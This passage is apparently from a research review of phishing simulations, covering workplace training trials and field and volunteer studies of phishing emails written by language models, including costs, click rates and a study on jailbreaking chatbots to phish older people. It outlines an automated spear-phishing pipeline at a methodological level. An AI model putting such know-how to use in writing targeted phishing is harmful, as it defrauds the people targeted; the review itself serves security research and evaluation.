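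In the comparison group, about a third of those sent the final email clicked and 22% filled in the password field. The share who filled it in was 16% after the information emails, 14% after the earlier test and 13% after both. The earlier test, a single fake email with a short explanation, therefore reduced the share by more than a third, and adding the three information emails made almost no further difference. The researchers did not check whether the passwords were real and could not rule out that employees became careful because they realised their employer was watching.

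A general warning works less well than one attached to the message. The information emails reduced the share of recipients who clicked by about a fifth, from a baseline of one third. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month study, a banner on the suspicious email cut clicks by about two thirds. The workplaces and emails differed, so the two reductions are not strictly comparable, but a warning that appears when readers are deciding whether to click requires them to remember much less.

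The ministry experiment also shows how a leaked warning can distort a result. After the early test, one division posted an online notice saying the email was fake. Employees in the comparison group could also read the notice, which probably made them warier. When the researchers excluded that division, the estimated effect of the early test on giving away a password grew from 7.8 to 11.2 points. However, the remaining groups were no longer well matched, so the larger estimate may not be more accurate.

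About 15% of the employees who received the early test clicked on it, and more than 20% of the same employees clicked on the final email. The final email was probably a better lure, since about a third of the comparison group clicked on it. Without that group, the early test would have appeared to make employees more careless.

### How long the effect lasts

The ministry's effect was still present after forty days. A later Dutch trial tested longer periods with 33,016 employees of 667 small and medium-sized companies. The researchers randomly assigned companies to different gaps between two simulated phishing emails. According to the OECD's *Enhanced cybersecurity of SMEs*, 9.9% of employees who had received a test about a month earlier clicked, compared with 19.8% of those who had not yet received one. After 2.5 or 3.5 months, there was no significant difference.

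The journal article on this trial, *Falling and failing (to learn)* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues, 2025), describes the effect more cautiously, as short-term and "non-systematic", so the halving after one month may overstate what a company can expect. Together, the two Dutch studies suggest that a single test makes people more careful for perhaps one or two months.

The fading of reminders may help explain why Lain and colleagues found a benefit in one study and none in the other. The emails came a few weeks apart in the 2024 study, but about two months apart on average in the 15-month study, long enough that a reminder would mostly have worn off. Fading does not explain why people who had seen the training page clicked more.

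Changing the training schedule may slow forgetting. *Phish me once shame on you phish me twice shame on me* describes an eight-month study of more than 8,000 employees that compared three schedules for embedded training. Employees retained more over the long term when the gaps between sessions gradually lengthened.

### Feedback for everyone

If the reminder produces most of the benefit, giving it only to people who click means most employees miss out, because most don't click in any given month. Dezhi Yin, Matthew Mullarkey and two colleagues tested an alternative in three randomised field experiments published in *MIS Quarterly*. Some participants got immediate feedback if they clicked. In other groups, everyone got a follow-up message days later, whether or not they had clicked.

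University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) reports that feedback to everyone worked better and kept people alert for months. The participants were thousands of students, so the result may not carry over to employees, who have a manager to worry about. The announcement gives no click rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. KnowBe4, a security company that sells phishing simulations, provided research funding, expertise and software licences for more than 12,000 users. According to Mullarkey, the company is already using the findings.

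The new method differs from embedded training in both timing and reach, and either could explain the improvement. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Casting a Wider Net to Detect Phishing Scams*, co-author Gert-Jan de Vreede suggests that people become defensive when told of a mistake immediately, and absorb more when everyone gets the same message later. Lain and colleagues' 2024 study offers some evidence on timing alone, because it gave delayed training only to people who had failed. It found no significant difference between immediate and next-day training, but only the next-day training was compulsory, so the comparison does not fully isolate timing. Reach is the more likely explanation, and the ministry's short message to everyone is consistent with it.

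### Why click rates change over time

A falling click rate can come from learning, suspicion, fatigue or a change in the sample. Each should leave different traces in the data.

| Cause | Effect on clicks | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A lasting fall, including on unfamiliar lures | People still act on genuine emails |
| Suspicion | A fall that fades over weeks | People also distrust genuine emails |
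| Fatigue | A fall if people stop reading, a rise if they stop checking | Reports of phishing decline |
| Change in the sample | A rise or a fall | The change disappears among people present throughout |

The Dutch results look more like suspicion than learning. At the ministry, employees became more careful after a message that taught them almost nothing. In the company trial, people who clicked saw advice on recognising phishing, but there was no significant effect after 2.5 months or more. However, a forgotten lesson would look the same as faded suspicion. To distinguish learning from suspicion, researchers would need to know how the same employees treated genuine emails, because employees who ignored real invoices as well as fake ones would also have a low click rate. Baillon and colleagues had no such data, although the ministry's security staff did not report a problem with false alarms.

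Evidence of fatigue is weaker. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month study, employees reported suspicious emails at a steady rate. But reporting was voluntary, and 90% of those who reported anything sent in six emails or fewer, so the steady total could hide considerable fatigue among individuals. In the 2024 interviews, some employees objected to compulsory training as a burden on top of their other courses.

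Tóth and colleagues' study shows how much the sample can matter. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The researchers credit training, but they had no untrained comparison group. In the summer, about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week, and people on leave click on few emails. When new staff joined, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues.

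Suppose established employees fail 4% of tests and new ones fail 12%. If new employees make up a tenth of the workforce, the overall rate is 4.8%. If the company stopped hiring and the newcomers caught up, the rate would fall to 4%, even though the established staff had learned nothing. Following only people employed throughout the study removes this effect but leaves out the newcomers, who are most at risk.

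### Reused panels and warned participants in AI tests

AI developers face the same problem when they recruit participants for each new model from the same online panel. A participant who learns at the end of one study that the investment service was fake will probably be warier in the next. If wariness had as large an effect as in the Dutch ministry, where 14% gave away a password instead of 22%, a new model would appear more than a third less effective than an equally persuasive older one. The developer might then wrongly conclude that its safety training had worked.

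Evaluators can better address this by running the old model again alongside the new one and assigning participants to them at random. A comparison group in the later study would not solve the problem. Its members would be just as wary, but they might have nothing to resist if they only read neutral text, so the measured effect of the conversation could still shrink. Evaluators can also record how many similar studies each person has taken part in and check whether experienced participants respond differently from new ones.

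Telling participants beforehand that an AI may try to influence them changes the result in the same way. An evaluator can measure the size of this change by warning a random half of the participants, as Baillon and colleagues did. The unwarned half shows how the model might affect people who are not expecting persuasion, and the difference between the halves shows how much protection a warning offers. Some conversations should contain sound advice, to test whether the warning helps people tell good advice from bad or makes them reject both.

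A test with one conversation per person is also weak evidence about the effects of months of use. If a model changes the minds of 10% of participants in one conversation, the share it influences at least once over eight conversations could be anywhere from 10% to well over half, depending on whether the same people are persuaded each time. Testing the same people on several unrelated topics would show how much this overlap matters. If the conversations are all on one topic, though, the first may use up the model's best arguments or make the person easier to persuade in the second. Evaluators could borrow the design of the Dutch company trial, varying the number and spacing of earlier conversations before the same final one.

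Researchers who study AI persuasion also need to know whether a changed opinion lasts, which a click rate cannot show. They have to ask both the persuaded group and a comparison group again after, say, a month, because opinions also drift on their own. People who drop out make the answer less certain. Suppose a model changes the minds of 300 participants, 180 of them return a month later, and 120 of those still hold the new opinion. The change lasted in 67% of those who returned. Among all 300, it could be anywhere from 40%, if everyone who stayed away had changed back, to 80%, if none had.

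## Workplace experiments with AI-written phishing

The studies described so far used phishing emails written by people. Since 2023, a few organisations have sent their staff simulated phishing emails written by language models. These experiments test whether a model's emails fool more people than ordinary phishing emails do, and whether they fool as many as a skilled human writer's emails.

### Four kinds of email at a German university

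Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient, using facts about that person. It used to take a lot of work, because somebody had to research each target. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested whether software could do this work for a whole institution. They sent one simulated phishing email to each of 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany. The employees included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

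The researchers first searched the web for each employee's email address. They found public information about 4,010 people and nothing about the other 3,731, who could therefore only receive generic emails. Of the 4,010, they randomly chose 100 to receive spear phishing emails written by a human and 600 to receive generic emails. The remaining 3,310 received spear phishing emails written by AI.

| Kind of email | Writer | Content | Emails sent | Reported click rate |
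|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | Small language models | Different for each person, mostly academic invitations and requests | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Human spear phishing | A senior phishing researcher | Different for each person, from the same invented senders | 100 | 24.2% |
| AI generic | GPT-4o | One invitation to a survey on internal communications | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Human generic | Adapted from the university's earlier training emails | One request to change a file-sharing password | 2,166 | 4.1% |

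For the AI spear phishing, the software condensed the public information about each person into a short profile, matched the person with an invented sender and wrote an email. It used freely available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues chose them because a real attacker might avoid commercial AI services to stay hidden, and because the university's privacy rules required local processing. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content.

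The human writer was limited to five minutes for reading up to five web pages about each person and two minutes for writing the email.

One week before the first phishing email, the university told all staff that an exercise was coming, without saying exactly when. The message linked to training material and asked employees to delete suspicious emails. Participation was mandatory, without consent or a way to withdraw. The phishing emails went out over two weeks from an outside server that the university had exempted from its spam filter. The exemption probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran them through it.

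### Three cents per email

The AI spear phishing cost about $0.03 per email, or $120 for 4,010 emails. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimate about $100 for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, $150 for 3,310 people. The human writer needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails.

At these rates, each click on an AI-written email cost about 30 cents, while each click on a human-written one took 29 minutes of expert work. But a generic email costs almost nothing to write, so an attacker deciding whether to personalise would look at the cost of each additional click gained. For the AI-written emails, that was roughly 70 cents, based on how often similar people clicked on the generic emails. None of these figures include the time needed to build the software, set up the senders or check the emails.

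A person who can write eight or nine spear phishing emails an hour will save them for valuable targets, but when AI can write them for three cents each, it makes sense to send one to everyone with a public profile.

### Which recipients to compare

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. They divided the click rate for all spear phishing, 10.8% of delivered emails, by the rate for all generic phishing, 3.9%. The spear phishing rate includes the human writer's emails, but leaving them out lowers the ratio only to 2.6, because they made up 99 of the 3,276 spear phishing emails that arrived.

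A larger error comes from comparing different kinds of people. Everyone who received spear phishing had a public profile, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without one. When both groups received the same generic emails, 5.9% of people with a public profile clicked, compared with 3.6% of people without one, so part of the reported effect comes from differences between the recipients. People who can't be found through a web search may have jobs that involve less email, or accounts they seldom use.

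The researchers had set aside 600 people with public profiles to receive generic emails as a check for this kind of bias, and this group provides a fairer comparison. Of these emails, 547 arrived and 32 drew a click, a rate of 5.9%. The AI spear phishing drew 330 clicks on 3,177 delivered emails, or 10.4%. The click rate for personalised emails was therefore about 1.8 times as high, rather than 2.74 times. The table shows the ratio recalculated from the counts published by Czybik and colleagues.

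| Spear phishing included | Recipients of generic phishing included | Denominator | Click rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human | Everyone | Emails delivered | 10.8% and 3.9% | 2.7 |
| AI only | Everyone | Emails delivered | 10.4% and 3.9% | 2.6 |
| AI only | People with public profiles | Emails delivered | 10.4% and 5.9% | 1.8 |
| AI only | People with public profiles | Emails sent | 10.0% and 5.3% | 1.9 |

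The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.8 runs from roughly 1.25 to 2.5, based on the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, √(1/330 − 1/3177 + 1/32 − 1/547), which is about 0.18. Most of that standard error comes from the 1/32 term, so the small number of clicks on generic emails limits the precision. Personalised emails clearly did better, but the gain could be anything from modest to large.

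The choice of recipients also affects what Czybik and colleagues say about training. In 2024 the university had sent two similar password emails, which caught 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff. The new email caught 4.1%, and the researchers suggest that employees are getting better at spotting generic phishing, though they note that holidays and inactive accounts may also explain the lower rate. Among people with public profiles, the new email caught 14 of 283, or 4.9%. The confidence interval for that rate, roughly 3% to 8%, includes both earlier rates.

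### Emails sent, delivered or opened

The paper's main results use two different denominators. The 10.0% for AI spear phishing is a share of emails sent, while the 3.7% and 4.1% for generic phishing are shares of emails delivered. This makes the AI spear phishing look slightly less effective than it was. Using the same denominator matters much less than comparing similar people, as the last two rows of the table show.

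The choice of denominator matters more for the two generic emails. The server recorded 80% of the AI-written emails and 89% of the human-written ones as delivered. The researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, so dead addresses should have been about equally common in both. Something about the emails or how the system sent them must have differed. People clicked in 3.0% of the AI-written emails sent and 3.6% of the human-written ones. Among delivered emails, the rates were closer, at 3.7% and 4.1%.

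If undelivered emails bounced for technical reasons, an evaluator should divide clicks by emails delivered. If a filter blocked them because of how they were written, emails sent is the better denominator, because getting past the filter is part of the writer's skill. Publishing the number of emails sent, delivered and clicked for each group, as Czybik and colleagues do, lets readers calculate both rates.

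Without that detail, the same experiment can be reported with different figures. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), an announcement by the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, calls AI phishing "three times as effective" at the top but later gives a factor of 2.4, which matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%.

### Personalisation or a better story?

Even the ratio of 1.8 may reflect more than personalisation. Each generic group received a single lure, either a survey invitation or a password request, while the AI spear phishing consisted of thousands of different emails about conferences, collaborations and seminars. A conference invitation with no personal details might fool more academics than a password request, particularly just after a warning about phishing.

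At UC San Diego Health, click rates for different lures sent to the same workforce varied by as much as 29 percentage points. In Braunschweig, the click rates for personalised and generic emails differed by 4.5 points, so the choice of story could explain the whole gap. The confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.5 accounts only for chance in who clicked, not for the effect of the story.

The experiment cannot show that an email works better because it contains facts about the reader, since the software chose the topics as well as the personal details. Which of the two made the emails effective hardly matters to a university defending itself, because the combination worked. To test the effect of the personal details, researchers could send some staff the same kinds of invitation without them. They could also send some staff an email written for a colleague in the same department, which would keep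 the topic plausible but make the details wrong.

Persuasion tests need the same control. If a model given participants' age and politics persuades more people than a fixed leaflet, the personal information may have helped, or the model may have written a better argument. The comparison group should discuss the same topic with the same model, but the model should not be given their personal information.

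### Why the longest profiles drew the fewest clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups of about equal size by the length of the profile the software had written. The click rate for people with long profiles was half that of the others, although the researchers had expected more information to make the emails more convincing. The table compares these click rates with those for the generic emails, combining the survey and the password request.

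| Length of profile | AI spear phishing (of emails delivered) | Generic phishing (of emails delivered) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as everybody else, so they do not seem to be more careful in general. The AI's personalised emails worked barely better on them than generic ones. Each generic rate is based on only 10 to 12 clicks, so the three ratios are imprecise. The drop from 12% to 6% is much more certain, because each of those groups had more than 1,000 people.

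Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop to models paraphrasing and drifting off the subject when they had a lot of material. A model with little material repeated the few facts it had, and the email stayed short and specific. As evidence, the researchers compared the words in the web pages, the profiles and the emails. About 70% of the emails based on long profiles shared almost none of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

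These differences are small compared with a halving of the click rate, and another measure does not match the clicks well. The overlap in wording between the source material and the profile fell from 0.40 for short profiles to 0.28 for medium and 0.20 for long ones, but clicks barely changed between short and medium profiles. The emails also reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Because long profiles contain more words, people with long profiles probably received more personal material than the others. The study recorded clicks anonymously and analysed them by group, so it cannot show whether the vaguer emails were the ones that failed.

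Mistakes in the personal details may be a better explanation. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers judge AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs. With each added layer of detail, the odds of a worker saying they would click rose by 28%, but details that were wrong or out of place made people suspicious. The workers had typed in the details themselves, so most were presumably correct. In Braunschweig the software found them on the web, and it sometimes combined details from people with similar names. Noticing one mistake can be enough to make a recipient suspicious, and longer lists of details are more likely to contain one. If each detail has a 5% chance of being wrong, an email with two details is free of errors about 90% of the time, and one with ten about 60% of the time.

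Habit could also play a part, since people with long public records are probably established academics, who get many unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to ignore them. Generic emails about passwords and surveys would not reveal such a habit. The study tested neither explanation.

*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis about a professional services firm, also found no advantage in individual detail. More people completed the requested action when AI emails were tailored to the organisation than when they were tailored to the individual. The thesis reports that AI-personalised emails did better than generic ones, but this evidence is weaker because the generic results came from past campaigns, and the lures, the staff or their alertness may have changed since then.

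### AI against professional writers

*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human writers at a large American university. The study covered lateral phishing, in which an attacker breaks into a colleague's account and writes from it. Unlike the Braunschweig emails, which came from strangers outside the university, these appeared to come from inside, often from the recipient's supervisor.

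The study covers about 9,000 employees and 11 months of 2023, but GPT-4 wrote only the emails sent in November. People wrote those sent from January to October. The main comparison is between October and November.

| Writer | Story | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (October) | Supervisor asks for conference pictures | 4,539 | 63.3% | 37.5% | 7.7% |
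| GPT-4 (November) | Supervisor asks for holiday party ideas | 6,070 | 57.3% | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Human (October) | Urgent request from human resources | 4,317 | 56.2% | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 (November) | New food options on campus | 2,925 | 33.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% |

Overall, the human-written emails got 26.6% of recipients to click and 7.3% to enter data, compared with 16.7% and 6.8% for GPT-4's. Galiopoulos and colleagues conclude that the two were about equally effective, which is true of data entry but not of clicks. The totals also depend on which stories each writer happened to get. For example, GPT-4's email about food was unlikely to make anyone give up a password.

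The supervisor emails are the closest match. The human email drew more clicks, but 44% of the people who clicked on GPT-4's emails entered data, compared with 21% for the human one. The stories asked for different things, so these differences may have little to do with the writing. An evaluator should choose the main outcome before the test, since otherwise they could declare either writer the winner afterwards.

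The choice of denominator also affects comparisons among GPT-4's own emails. Among all recipients, the click rate for its supervisor emails was nearly six times the rate for its food email. Among people who opened the email, the rates were 40% and 12%, a ratio of just over three. The rest of the gap arose earlier, when people saw the sender and subject line and decided whether to open the message. Dividing by emails opened makes the comparison more precise if the tester gives every writer the same sender and subject line, but it leaves out part of the writer's work if the writer composes the subject line.

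Half of GPT-4's supervisor emails greeted the recipient by first name, and the other half began with "Hi Team". The "Hi Team" emails drew more clicks, 25.6% against 20.1%. They were more believable because a supervisor collecting ideas for a party would normally write to everyone at once.

A journal version of the study, published in 2025, removes the main flaw of the earlier comparison by matching the topics. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails on the same three topics for 9,129 employees, although three topics are still few. The two click rates were 12.15% and 10.92% of recipients, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size if each writer's emails went to half of the staff. Galiopoulos and colleagues conclude that the AI's emails were as effective as the professional's, and in some cases more so.

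In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails in companies, alongside "quishing" (phishing with QR codes). According to Czybik and colleagues, the study had 36,699 participants and found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, with AI emails sometimes outperforming traditional ones. Czybik and colleagues classify the emails as generic, so untailored emails seem to have drawn clicks at three times the rate of the personalised ones in Braunschweig.

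That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of personalisation, because the workplaces and lures differed and Braunschweig's staff had received a warning the week before. The summary also doesn't specify whether the 30% is a share of emails sent or of emails opened. Recipients at Galiopoulos and colleagues' university opened about half of GPT-4's emails, and at that rate 30% of emails opened would be about 15% of emails sent.

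### Is 10% a minimum and 24% a maximum?

Czybik and colleagues call their 10% a conservative lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They used small models, the employees knew an exercise was coming, and the university trains its staff regularly. The claim is reasonable for these employees. Baillon and colleagues found that people click less after receiving information about phishing, so more people would probably have fallen for the same emails without the announcement.

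The argument about small models is plausible but less well supported. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models, but the researchers did not measure whether better profiles lead to more clicks. In the Utrecht thesis, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly.

The lower bound also does not carry over to other workplaces. The emails imitated academic invitations, and many recipients have jobs in which strangers write to them about their work. Staff at a factory or a bank might click less often.

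BIFOLD argues that the true effect of personalisation is also larger than the study found. This does not follow from the warning, which could just as well have exaggerated the effect. The warning may have reduced clicks on generic emails more than on personalised ones, because phishing training usually covers password requests and the human-written generic email closely resembled the university's earlier training emails. If, for example, it had cut clicks on generic emails from 9% to 6% and on personalised ones from 12% to 10%, the ratio of personalised to generic clicks would have risen from 1.3 to 1.7. Measuring the warning's effect on this ratio would have required a group of employees who received no warning.

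The evidence for the upper bound is even weaker. Czybik and colleagues say that better models could achieve at most the human writer's click rate of 24.2%. That rate comes from 24 clicks on 99 delivered emails, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%. The human clearly outperformed the small models on comparable people, by a factor of about 2.3. But this was one person spending seven minutes on each email, who might have done better with an hour. The researchers also write that their AI emails may not match attacks that intelligence services prepare over weeks, which suggests that they do not regard seven minutes of work as the limit of human skill.

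There is also no reason a model could not outperform a person. GPT-4 matched a communications professional in Galiopoulos and colleagues' second comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), which tested 101 participants, reported a 54% click rate for both AI and human experts. The 24.2% is best read as one expert's result under time pressure.

AI persuasion tests that use a human baseline should treat it the same way. With a single human persuader, an evaluator cannot tell whether that person is unusually good or bad at persuasion. Ten people holding ten conversations each would give a more useful baseline than one person holding a hundred, because the results would show how much human persuaders differ. The evaluator should also report how much time, information and pay the persuaders received, since a model that beats hurried volunteers may still lose to a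 professional with a day to prepare.

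## Volunteer trials and surveys of AI-written phishing

Employees in Braunschweig clicked on 10.0% of the AI-written spear phishing emails sent to them, compared with 54% in a trial with volunteers. Researchers often prefer volunteers because no employer has to agree to the test and participants can explain afterwards why they clicked. Surveys are even easier to run because participants only rate phishing emails or say what they would do. But people who have signed up for a study may not behave like employees opening ordinary mail.

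### A trial with 101 volunteers

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial behind the 54% figure, which first appeared in a 2024 preprint. The researchers recruited people through flyers around university campuses and messages to university email groups, and offered a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants gave their university and field of work when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails based on this information, but did not tell them until the end that the emails were phishing and that the study recorded clicks.

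The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, each of which received a different kind of email:

- **Ordinary phishing.** The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and reworded it until email programs stopped blocking it. The final version advertised a research workshop with a fee. They expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click.
- **Human expert.** The researchers wrote one email for the whole group. A supposed scholar at a leading university invited the reader to join a research project with few places and a deadline.
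- **AI.** Software searched the web for each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote an individual email.
- **AI with human help.** Two researchers could correct the software's work. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by a word or two, and the background research for 8%.

The table shows the number of clicks implied by the published percentages, with 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

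| Email | Clicked | Click rate (of participants in the group) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 37% to 73% |

The AI emails did better than the ordinary phishing email by 42 percentage points, with an interval from about 20 to 65. As in Braunschweig, the emails differed in their stories as well as their personal details, and the ordinary email also asked for a fee. Among the people in the two AI groups who explained their reaction, about 40% said the personal details made them trust the email.

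### Why equal click rates do not show equal skill

The AI and the human expert had almost the same click rate, but the groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a large difference in skill. The standard error of the difference is √(0.542 × 0.458/24 + 0.538 × 0.462/26), or about 14 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI being 28 points worse to 27 points better. Heiding and colleagues had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants to detect a large difference between groups, but showing that two click rates are within five points of each other would take about 760 people per group.

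The human expert's result also comes from a single lure, a problem that more participants would not have solved. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link mistakenly covered the last 25 words of the email as well as the intended phrase. Eight of those 11 people clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the 13 who received the correct version (38%). The researchers suggest that the large link attracted attention or that the mistake made the email seem more human, though they note that the difference could be chance. A link several lines long is also easy to press by accident. The AI beat the expert if the correct version's rate is closer to the truth, but lost if the faulty version's rate is closer.

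The tasks also differed, since the AI wrote to each person about their own work while the expert wrote something broad enough to interest everyone in the group. The result may mean that a good general story works as well on academics as researching each person does.

This difference in tasks also affects the paper's estimate that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The estimate assumes one minute of human time for each AI email and 30 minutes for each expert email, roughly the time needed to research and write to one person. But the expert's click rate comes from a single email sent to 24 people, so 30 minutes of work comes to 75 seconds per person, and most of the AI's advantage in time disappears. Heiding and colleagues point out that a shared email would probably fail with a more varied audience. The expert would then need 30 minutes per person, but nobody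 has measured the click rate for expert emails written that way.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study of 112 people that preceded the trial. The study compared automatically generated emails with ones written by hand according to a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts. The researchers judged that 25% of the AI emails from 2023 needed no changes, compared with 71% in the later trial. They were grading their own systems' work, and the 2023 scores are all 0%, 25% or 50%, which suggests that the scores are based on only a handful of emails. The models probably improved, but these scores are a poor measure of how much.

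### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older people. The researchers recruited participants from a seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California, for what they described as a behavioural study on emails. Each person received one to three emails within a few days.

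Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, with a confidence interval from 6% to 18%. As a share of the 268 emails sent, the rate was 4.5%. The paper calls these people "compromised", but they had only followed a link to a page about the study. In a real attack, some might have stopped before giving away a password or money.

The study had no younger participants and no ordinary phishing emails, so it cannot show whether older people are more vulnerable or whether AI makes phishing more effective. It also provides little evidence about which model is the most dangerous. Meta's model drew 8 clicks from 91 emails and Grok drew 3 from 83, while DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 drew none. But *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, the Reuters investigation that included this trial, reports that the trial used only nine different emails from five chatbots. According to the marketing news site MediaPost,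 reporters had picked these nine from several dozen as the most likely to fool people. Each model wrote only about two of the nine, so differences between individual emails could account for the whole ranking.

### Workers who knew the emails were fake

Francia and colleagues told their 180 American workers in advance that they would see fictional, AI-generated phishing. They did this because the most personal emails, which name a colleague and a shared project, would have been hard to justify sending to real inboxes. GPT-4o used job details supplied by each participant to write them eight emails, two at each of four levels of personal detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

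| Information given to the model | Average convincingness (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each level added 2.40 points of convincingness (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 3.51) and raised a given person's odds of saying "open the link" by 28% (13% to 46%). The overall percentage rose less than this implies, because people differ greatly in how readily they say they would click. Raising the odds by 28% three times from the bottom level's 31.9% would give about 50%, but the actual figure at the top level was 43.0%.

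The increase was also uneven. Adding the person's responsibilities did not change the share who said they would open the link, and much of the rise at the top level seems to come from mentioning the coworker. At that level, 300 of the 358 emails came from a named person who mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. The published percentages imply that they said so for only 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is lower than at the bottom level. The model chose which emails mentioned the coworker, so this comparison is not randomised, but it suggests that mentioning a coworker may matter more than the amount of detail.

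Personal detail also changed what people said they would do if they did not click. Of these answers, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share choosing simply to delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If real employees behave the same way, personalised phishing draws more clicks and also leaves the security team with fewer warnings.

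The percentages themselves are a poor guide to real behaviour. Participants knew every email was phishing, so those who chose "open the link" must have imagined how they would react if they did not know. They also had to choose an action, whereas employees ignore most simulated phishing emails. Francia and colleagues therefore describe their figures as stated intentions rather than estimates of real clicks.

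### Emails written for somebody else

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports a survey from May 2026 in which 70 people recruited online each rated five emails. Half of the participants saw three AI-written phishing emails, and the other half saw three real phishing emails from an industry archive. Everyone also saw two harmless emails. The AI-written emails drew on public Instagram posts. The researchers decided that testing these emails on the people who had written the posts would be unethical, so participants judged emails addressed to other people. The researchers did not mention that the study was about AI.

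Participants rated how suspicious the emails were on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the AI phishing an average of 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. The harmless emails scored 3.11 in the group that saw AI phishing and 2.83 in the other group, so participants found the AI phishing less suspicious than the harmless emails.

This comparison favours the AI emails in two ways. The phishing archive contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably leaves out the most convincing ones. The harmless emails came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and internal messages from an unfamiliar company can easily look odd. A lower score than the Enron emails therefore does not mean that people would trust an AI email more than a real message from a colleague.

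The two surveys also measure different effects of personalisation. Francia and colleagues' participants could tell whether a detail about their job was right, and about a third of their comments on personal details were negative, often because a detail was wrong or vague. Participants in the Instagram survey saw emails with personal identifiers removed and could judge only whether an email looked personal. An email that mentioned a trip the recipient never took would look as personal to them as one that mentioned a real trip. They were less suspicious of emails they rated as more personalised, with a correlation of −0.49, but this may partly reflect a general impression of each email, since the same person gave both ratings.

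### Do ratings predict clicks?

Researchers can test whether ratings predict behaviour only if they have ratings and behaviour for the same emails or the same people. *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) compares ratings and clicks for 84 simulated phishing emails. The clicks came from an earlier field experiment, in which 158 people each received 21 of the emails at home, one a day, without knowing that the study was about phishing. The ratings came from 97 students, who knew that their task was to spot suspicious emails and rated emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious".

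Emails that the students found less suspicious had tended to draw more clicks, but the rank correlation was only −0.22 (p = 0.048), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to almost zero. If both measures followed bell curves, the less suspicious of two emails would have drawn more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The true relationship may be stronger, because the click rates were imprecise. Each email went to only about 40 people, and 40 of the 84 emails drew no clicks. An email with a 5% chance of fooling each recipient would draw no clicks from 40 people about 13% of the time, and its result would then be the same as that of an email that never works.

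In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days. The participants believed the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others". Afterwards, they rated 40 phishing and safe emails in the laboratory. Those who were better at telling phishing from safe emails had been slightly less susceptible at home, with a correlation of −0.21. The susceptibility measure was crude because it gave one point each for ever opening an email, ever clicking a link and ever submitting information.

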